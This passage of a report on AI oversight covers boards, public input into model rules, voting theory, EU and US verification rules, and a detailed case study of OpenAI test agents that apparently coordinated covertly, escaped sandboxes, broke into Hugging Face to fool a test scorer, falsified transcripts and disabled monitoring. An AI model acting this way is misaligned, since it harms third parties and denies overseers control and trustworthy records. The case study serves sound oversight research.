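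The board was able to find the problem with cross-check once someone told it where to look, and its investigation got results. Meta admitted to "a lack of governance", and the board made 32 recommendations. In the first half of 2023, Meta dealt with 90% of the cases in its review queues in 96% less time than in the previous half-year.

A board's access to information can matter more than its members' judgment. Suppose a company plans 20 releases that should be stopped. If management shows the board the evidence in half of these cases, and the board recognizes the danger in 90% of the cases it sees, it will stop nine releases. Replacing the members with perfect judges would raise this to ten, while showing the original members all the evidence would raise it to 18.

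A company can make its board less dependent on management for information by giving it the right to demand documents, a channel for whistleblowers, and reports from people who don't answer to management. It would also help if evaluators could speak to directors privately. Schuett and colleagues expect the most objective information to come from internal auditors and outside assessors, but they advise boards to cross-check everything.

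Another objection is that companies appoint and pay their own overseers. The Real Facebook Oversight Board, a group of outside experts, formed in response to Meta's board to demand more independence and regulation. An irrevocable trust solves part of the problem, as does letting the board choose its own members. A longer funding commitment would solve more of it, because a board funded for ten years would have less reason to worry about next year's negotiations than one funded for two. Gujarat's reform went further by paying auditors from a central fund. Several AI companies could likewise finance a single board, so that none could close it by withdrawing. That would bring it closer to the bodies that set rules for a whole industry.

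A board can also make a company less careful. Schuett and colleagues worry that other teams will assess risks less thoroughly if they expect the board to catch what they miss. Suppose a team that used to miss 10% of serious faults relaxes and misses 20%. The board would then have to catch half of the missed faults to bring the rate back to 10%. Schuett and colleagues suggest making it clear to everyone how much the board checks, which is sensible but may not be enough when a deadline is near.

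Most boards meet too rarely for the pace of AI development. Members of Meta's board work part-time, but the board can act fast when it has to. In 2023, it published its first rulings on the war between Israel and Hamas 12 days after announcing the cases. Even that might be too slow for a frontier developer. Anthropic released Fable 5 only a week after writing that it still lacked the necessary safeguards. If a board had opened a case the day Anthropic wrote that and taken 12 days, it would have ruled five days after the release, when the government's order had already taken the model offline.

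How much this matters depends on whether a release can go ahead while the board deliberates. If it can go ahead unless the board objects, a slow board has almost no effect, and management benefits from informing it late. If a release must wait for the board's approval, as a new drug waits for a regulator's, delay costs the company money, so management has a reason to send complete information early. Such a rule would put pressure on members to approve releases quickly, and they would need more time and staff than most boards have had. It would also require a company to give up control over when it releases a model, which few are likely to do unless a law or an attorney general requires it.

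## Multi-stakeholder bodies and public input

Oversight boards and the evaluators who report to them need a standard by which to judge a release. Multi-stakeholder bodies can help supply it by saying what an AI system should value and writing the detailed rules that auditors check it against. They can also license or supervise the auditors.

A self-audit can't decide what a system should value, because a system can check itself only against a standard it already has. Suppose a chatbot checks whether its answer to a question about abortion was balanced. If it defines balance as equal space for two sides, it may detect that one side got twice as much, but not that the answer should have covered four positions or that most people wanted only the medical facts. A self-audit can also find that two rules conflict, such as "be brief" and "mention every exception", but those rules don't determine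 which should take priority. An outside evaluator who tests a model against the company's own rules has the same limitation. Somebody has to choose the rules, and a company's staff are a small and unusual group to do that for hundreds of millions of users.

### Rules drafted by a thousand Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write the rules for a model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process, which built on Constitutional AI. In this training method, a model compares pairs of answers and learns to prefer those that better fit a written list of principles, called its constitution.

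1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, representative in age, gender, income and region. The researchers left out people who had no familiarity with generative AI.
2. On the online platform Polis, participants voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements.
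3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275.
4. They kept the statements with the broadest support, merged similar ones, and reworded them as instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful".
5. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on Anthropic's own, and kept everything else the same.

To measure support, the researchers first sorted participants by how they had voted, which produced two opinion groups. A statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, its overall support is 83%, but its score is 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. A statement that 80% of each group supports has less overall support but a higher score, 0.64.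 The cutoff was 0.723, which a statement reaches with about 85% support in each group.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring limits the majority's power, but only over groups large and distinct enough for the software to identify. If blind users made up 2% of one group and all of them opposed a statement, they would lower that group's support by at most two percentage points. The scoring also drops statements that divide the groups, so the constitution gives the least guidance on the most disputed questions.

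The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The resulting models were about equally good at math and language, but the public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

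On political questions, however, the public model's answers matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the other model's did, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often. People who have political opinions can still want a chatbot to stay out of politics, so a model that follows the public's rules won't necessarily give answers that match the public's opinions.

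The researchers had no direct way to measure how closely the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated whether models trained this way follow each specific principle. Anthropic's staff also made many of the choices. They helped write the 21 opening statements, decided what was irrelevant, and set the cutoff so that the public constitution would contain as many ideas as the company's own. They removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because a constitution couldn't give the model that ability. Many of today's AI agents can send email, so whether they should report illegal activity is now a practical question.

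Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this project to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The public therefore had a small direct influence on a commercial product, and the company decided how much influence to allow.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) started from existing rules in the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, looked at prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible replies and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec.

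The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. But that figure measures agreement with one OpenAI model's reading of OpenAI's rules. OpenAI points out that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the model's training rather than the rules.

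Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The reviewers had some good reasons not to follow the survey automatically. For example, they considered whether looser rules might allow large-scale political manipulation, which a participant judging one reply at a time had little reason to think about. But OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is still investing in.

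### Voting cycles and Arrow's theorem

Even with perfectly honest organizers, a group's preferences can fail to add up. Suppose three people rank three ways for a chatbot to handle a request for a one-sided political speech:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Write it | Write it with a warning | Refuse |
| Ben | Write it with a warning | Refuse | Write it |
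| Cleo | Refuse | Write it | Write it with a warning |

Ana and Cleo prefer writing the speech without a warning to writing it with one. Ana and Ben prefer writing it with a warning to refusing. Ben and Cleo prefer refusing to writing it without a warning. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

If the organizers hold two rounds, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, the option that sits out the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes picks the result. For example, if the first vote is between writing the speech with and without a warning, the version without one wins and then loses to refusal.

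The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. He considered rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking, and asked for four things:

- The rule gives a consistent group ranking, without cycles, for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers X to Y, so does the group.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how individuals order X and Y, not on where they put a third option.
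- There is no dictator, a person whose every preference becomes the group's.

With at least three options and two or more voters, no rule meets all four conditions.

A committee of the company's managers can have a cycle too, so the possibility of cycles is no reason to leave the decision to the company. Cycles also don't always occur. If Cleo preferred a warning to no warning, the version with a warning would beat both alternatives. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting produces a winner whenever the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favorite. A voting rule can also avoid cycles by giving up one of Arrow's conditions. A points system does this, but adding a third option can reverse the order of the other two.

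The Polis method escapes Arrow's theorem because it scores each statement separately and doesn't ask for rankings. But voting on separate statements can produce a contradiction. Suppose the three people agree that danger is the only good reason for a chatbot to refuse a request:

| | Is this topic dangerous? | Should it refuse dangerous topics? | Should it refuse this one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
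| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority can hold inconsistent views even when each person's views are consistent. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting method that meets a few conditions similar to Arrow's can always prevent this. A constitution based on public votes could therefore contain conflicting principles even if every participant's views were coherent. Huang and colleagues left such conflicts for the model to resolve, and they acknowledge that resolving them needs much more human input. Organizers could put the conflicts back to the participants, and they should at least publish the voting procedure before anyone knows which result it favors.

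### How Europe drafted its Code of Practice

A principle such as "be objective" is too vague for an auditor to check. The EU's AI Act also sets very broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, so the Code of Practice has to supply the details. According to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025), some of the experts who helped draft the code believed that nobody had turned legal rules for such models into detailed guidelines before.

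The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in four working groups. The process began in September 2024 and drew nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities. They could comment on each draft at meetings or, according to the European Commission, in writing within two weeks. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) reported a plan for four rounds, with the final text due by May 1, 2025, but the Commission did not receive it until July.

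One of the most disputed changes concerned discrimination. The second draft required developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this optional. The final Code tells them to consider risks to fundamental rights, but it names only four risks that they must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and similar weapons.

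Companies complained that the Code was too strict. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, an industry-friendly paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and described the working groups as led by civil society. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government also sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code.

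The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI privileged access. Civil society groups, by contrast, could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. The two campaign groups also planned to complain to the European Ombudsman that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies were again getting special access as the drafting ended.

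Complaints from both companies and campaigners don't show that the Code is balanced, because either group can complain about a text it has already changed in its favour. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, saw gains for both groups. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes him welcoming provisions on fundamental rights and copyright but also saying that developers had "obtained important concessions". A public record of who asked for each change, and why the chairs accepted or rejected it, would be better evidence of balance than the complaints.

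The number of participants is a poor measure of their influence. A company with a large legal team can study a long draft in two weeks more easily than a charity with one AI specialist. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some groups that praised the process as inclusive found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier. The Commission also had a reason to listen more closely to developers, because the Code is voluntary and would achieve little if none of them signed it. Most of the leading developers signed, but Meta refused despite the concessions.

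### Licensing the checkers

A multi-stakeholder body could also decide who is fit to audit AI systems. The best-developed proposal is for *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems under a government license. In the version that the non-profit Fathom promotes, the government decides what outcomes count as safe, competing IVOs test whether systems achieve them, and companies whose systems pass earn a mark of trust. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that this keeps the builder, the tester and the standard-setter separate.

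California has enacted a much weaker version. California's Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in *SB 813* (2026), names Fathom as the source of the bill, which changed greatly on its way through the legislature. The biggest changes concerned what a certificate would be worth if someone sued a developer for harm its AI had caused. The successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how this protection shrank:

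| Version | Effect of certification or an audit in court |
|---|---|
| First AI version | A defense against liability |
| Later version | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the plaintiff shows otherwise |
| Law of September 2026 | The audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The first version would have given companies a strong incentive to get certified and an equally strong one to seek the least demanding verifier. The final law reduces both incentives.

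Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. A state agency has until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for IVOs and procedures for suspending them. It must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. CIO Dive reported that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors. BSA, a software industry group, had opposed SB 813, partly because it didn't want a verification system specific to one state.

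Other states have moved more cautiously. Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April 2026, and Connecticut approved a voluntary pilot program with up to five verifiers the next month (Connecticut General Assembly, 2026).

In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory for the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to retain a licensed IVO and let it see unredacted records at any time. An IVO that found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. The bill would also stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk auditing duties on developers. It went to committee in July, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those 11 had reached the House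 floor.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, says that IVOs would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This requires a value judgment as well as technical analysis. Two verifiers could agree that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of helping to cause a deadly epidemic and still disagree about whether faster medical research justifies that risk. Unless the government says how to weigh benefits against risk, a private firm hired by the developer will have to decide which matters more to the public.

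### Shopping for a lenient verifier

Letting companies choose their verifiers can undermine the system even if every verifier is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of five verifiers has an independent 20% chance of missing it and certifying the model. A company that tries one verifier has a 20% chance of a false certificate. If it can try all five in private and publish only a favorable result, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

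California's law forbids payments that depend on the result, but lets an IVO accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses. The IVO can therefore still hope for repeat business, which also tempted Gujarat's auditors. The law requires IVOs to report each year on their methods, governance and funding, but not on which companies they turned down. Requiring companies to register each assessment before it starts, and to disclose how it ended, would make it much harder for them to retry in private.

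Anthropic (2026) warns of "evaluator shopping" in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for governments. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigor of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests pooled funding. These proposals resemble Gujarat's reform but lack its re-checks. Ratings based on published reasoning wouldn't be enough, because an evaluator can write a well-reasoned report and still miss a fault.

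Fathom still wants many competing verifiers, but it concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. It thinks participation should be compulsory where AI could cause a catastrophe. In that case, a government agency could assign the verifiers, and they could compete on the quality of their work for that agency.

### Forty older initiatives

Other industries have used multi-stakeholder bodies for decades, for example to certify timber and monitor working conditions in clothing factories. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) reviewed 40 of them after ten years of research. All 40 had governing bodies that represented several interest groups, set international standards that affect human rights, and had some way to show outsiders that members complied, such as monitoring or a complaints procedure. The review examined what the standards covered, how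 the initiatives checked compliance and handled complaints, and what evidence there was that they had helped anyone.

MSI Integrity found that multi-stakeholder initiatives had not protected people from abuses by corporations. It concluded that "this grand experiment has failed" and called for more effective regulation. In a passage reproduced in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Rethinking MSIs* (2020), it said the initiatives can be important places for learning, dialogue and building trust, but that nobody should rely on them to protect human rights. Its conclusion is more credible because the institute specialized in studying such initiatives and had little to gain from declaring that they don't work.

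Defenders thought the verdict went too far. One reply in *Rethinking MSIs*, a series of responses to the report from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, met the suggestion of abandoning these initiatives with "not so fast". There is a good case for caution. The review had no control group like the one in Gujarat, so it can show that abuses continued under the initiatives but not how many there would have been without them. Where a government can't or won't regulate, the alternative to a weak initiative may be nothing. But a weak initiative can also give politicians an excuse not to regulate, and the review can't show which effect is larger.

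Unlike voluntary initiatives, some AI bodies have a government behind them. On June 1, 2026, the EU established a scientific panel of 60 independent experts under the AI Act. TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) explains that the panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model, which activates the Commission's powers to investigate. A third of its members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer. MSI Integrity found that voluntary initiatives failed to detect abuses, and these powers address that failure, although the panel has no seats for companies or campaigners. TNW also notes that the rules still don't specify who will pay for the computing power an investigation needs.

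## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, and the company didn't realize this had happened until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside investigators have published accounts, so we can compare what each kind of check caught, and when.

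### Two alerts before the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate agents from the internet and each other. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

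According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the trouble started in May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other on an internal server that supplied them with software. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using these notes and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and their improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

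The server crashed on July 4. A second alert the next day led responders to evidence that an intruder had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. By July 8, the agents had a new message board and were on the internet again.

OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem twice before the attack, but people failed to handle the alerts properly. According to OpenAI, responders identified the message board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it or its significance in early July. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Senator Josh Hawley called the decision to keep testing reckless, according to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. Security teams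 get many alerts, and any alert can look obvious in hindsight, but two days isn't long to find out who took over a server used in a hacking test and how they did it.

On June 26, METR (2026), an outside evaluator, published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR knew that the model sometimes cheated and hid its misbehavior, but considered it "a reassuring sign" that OpenAI had caught this, because it suggested that the company would also catch worse tendencies. By OpenAI's later account, agents gained administrator access to the server that same day. METR was partly right, since the alert came a day later, but detection did little good because the test continued. METR had also evaluated Sol, while a different model carried out most of the attack, which is close to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

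### Hugging Face noticed first

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected them and cut off their access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement but didn't know whose agents they were, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

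OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, a third alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

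OpenAI might have worked this out alone, since the third alert came from its own monitoring. But Hugging Face had records from the target's side of the attack, and it didn't need OpenAI's permission to examine them or publish what it found. Few victims would investigate as well as Hugging Face, an AI company that used its own AI to analyze the intrusion.

### What the outside investigation corrected

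OpenAI disclosed on August 5 that its agents had been passing messages for months, as Fortune (2026) reported. By then the company had invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Their 91-page report and OpenAI's 37-page report both came out on August 26.

Earlier accounts described an attack by one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The outside report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

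It also changed the explanation. In July, OpenAI had reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, a flaw that ExploitGym's developers estimate affects 30% to 40% of the targets. The agents had found a way to cheat, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents attacked another company partly to get around this check, but OpenAI hadn't set one up.

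How to prevent this behavior depends on the agents' motive. If they had only been trying to get the answers, OpenAI could have solved much of the problem by keeping the answers out of reach. But an agent trying to fool the scorer has a reason to misbehave on any broken task.

Wijk and colleagues also found falsified records of the agents' actions in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. All the cases they noticed were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones, which is a problem for anyone who audits agents by reading transcripts.

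The investigators could say much less about OpenAI's own conduct, because their agreement barred them from assessing the safeguards, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. The account of the missed alerts comes from OpenAI. The company deserves credit for publishing such embarrassing facts, but the investigators didn't see its report beforehand and weren't asked to verify it. OpenAI also maintains that the safeguards on its commercial products would have recognized the activity as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought the safeguards against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their remit.

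### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and could request data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model behind most of the attack.

The agreement limited Wijk and colleagues to seven questions about the agents' behavior. It covered June 26 to July 13, though nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to them except where they note it. But they acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in,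 and that this influenced their drafting and redaction decisions. Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI in September whether it had restricted the investigators' access to any information.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used the main message board. Some of these were also in the first set. If OpenAI had refused, the report would have relied on less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually used.

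The investigators then estimated how much they were still missing, which auditors of AI models can rarely do. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The board gave them an independent list of events to check the transcripts against, though an incomplete one, because the agents also communicated elsewhere.

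Nobody could read all this material in six days. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyze them, and the agents wrote well over a thousand pages. Sol often took the attacking agents' point of view, and once failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. It also missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, which the investigators didn't notice for some time. Since Sol had taken part in the attack, they couldn't rule out that it was covering for the other agents. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported their warning that relying on Sol could weaken the findings. Another developer's model might have been safer, but using it would probably have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

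### What a thorough investigation would cost

METR estimated in October 2026 that a rigorous two-month study would cost over $10 million. That seems plausible, because sixty days of model use at the August rate would cost about $4 million, excluding staff pay.

The $71 million in commitments that METR had raised by August would cover at most seven such studies, even if METR spent nothing on its other work. METR already has more work than it can easily handle. Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent organizations feel "woefully under-resourced" compared with the pace of AI development.

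By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune. Studying all of them this thoroughly would cost at least $190 million. In July, METR itself had proposed that companies log every incident systematically and reserve deep investigations for the most serious ones. But someone has to decide which incidents are serious, and OpenAI's staff got that decision wrong on June 27. Outsiders could also investigate a few incidents chosen at random, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did with pollution readings. Studying a random fifth of the 19 cases, about four, would cost a little over $40 million.

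Frontier developers can afford this. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, and $10 million is 0.2% of that. The companies would have to provide the money because the evaluators can't afford it, perhaps through a central fund like Gujarat's. Embedded evaluators might need less time, because they would already know the company's systems before an incident.

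### What OpenAI reported about itself

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Part of the delay may have come before OpenAI itself noticed the breach. If so, faster reporting rules alone wouldn't have been enough, because OpenAI couldn't have reported the breach before finding it.

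Most of OpenAI's 19 published cases dated from May or June, before the Hugging Face attack. The count of 19 doesn't show how complete the company's reporting is. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has called the break-in one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), but he may be counting different things. Blumenthal's letter cites an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents "have been happening for a while" inside the company.

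Outsiders often depend on employees for information like this. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The Associated Press described the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

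Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both could be partly true, because an employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the company had forbidden. Either way, other employees now have a reason to be more guarded. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. A company that hosts evaluators should therefore write down in advance what employees may tell evaluators.

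### The legal response

Two legal experts argued, in a piece that Common Dreams covered, that no US agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the break-in. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined it did so with OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can demand documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. Meanwhile, senators sent questions, including 16 from Hawley, who gave OpenAI until October 1 to answer them and hand over records.

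California sued OpenAI on November 16. Bonta alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, making it a "public nuisance" under state law. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

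OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to the independent and technical reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards. Other developers have had similar incidents, including those Anthropic disclosed, but that doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests on June 27 or July 5.

The suit may also make companies more reluctant to report on themselves. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents had disabled monitoring, and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. A company that had disclosed nothing would have given him less to cite. New York's employers faced a similar incentive to withhold bad audits. A legal duty to report incidents, with penalties for failing to do so, would reduce the incentive to stay silent.

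By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. It plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters relayed on December 4. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. That argument could matter a great deal here because the main model in the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

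OpenAI had the earliest warnings and could have stopped the tests at any time, while the outsiders with legal powers arrived months after the attack:

| Check | What it knew | When | What it could compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company monitoring (OpenAI) | The agents' message board; the server takeover; the link to Hugging Face | June 27; July 5; July 20 | An immediate end to the tests and the shutdown of any model |
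| Outside evaluator (METR, with Redwood Research) | Sol's tendency to cheat; later, most of the agents' messages and transcripts | By June 26; from July 29 to August 16 | Nothing |
| Board (OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee) | Not public | Not public | Safety measures, up to halting a model's release |
| Regulator (European Commission) | The companies' disclosures and any answers to its questions | By mid-October, with formal investigations planned for as soon as December | Access to evaluate models, limits on sales, and fines, if the research exemption doesn't apply |
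| Court (San Francisco Superior Court) | California's allegations, which OpenAI disputes | From November 16 | Documents and testimony; changes to OpenAI's practices and repayment of profits if California wins |
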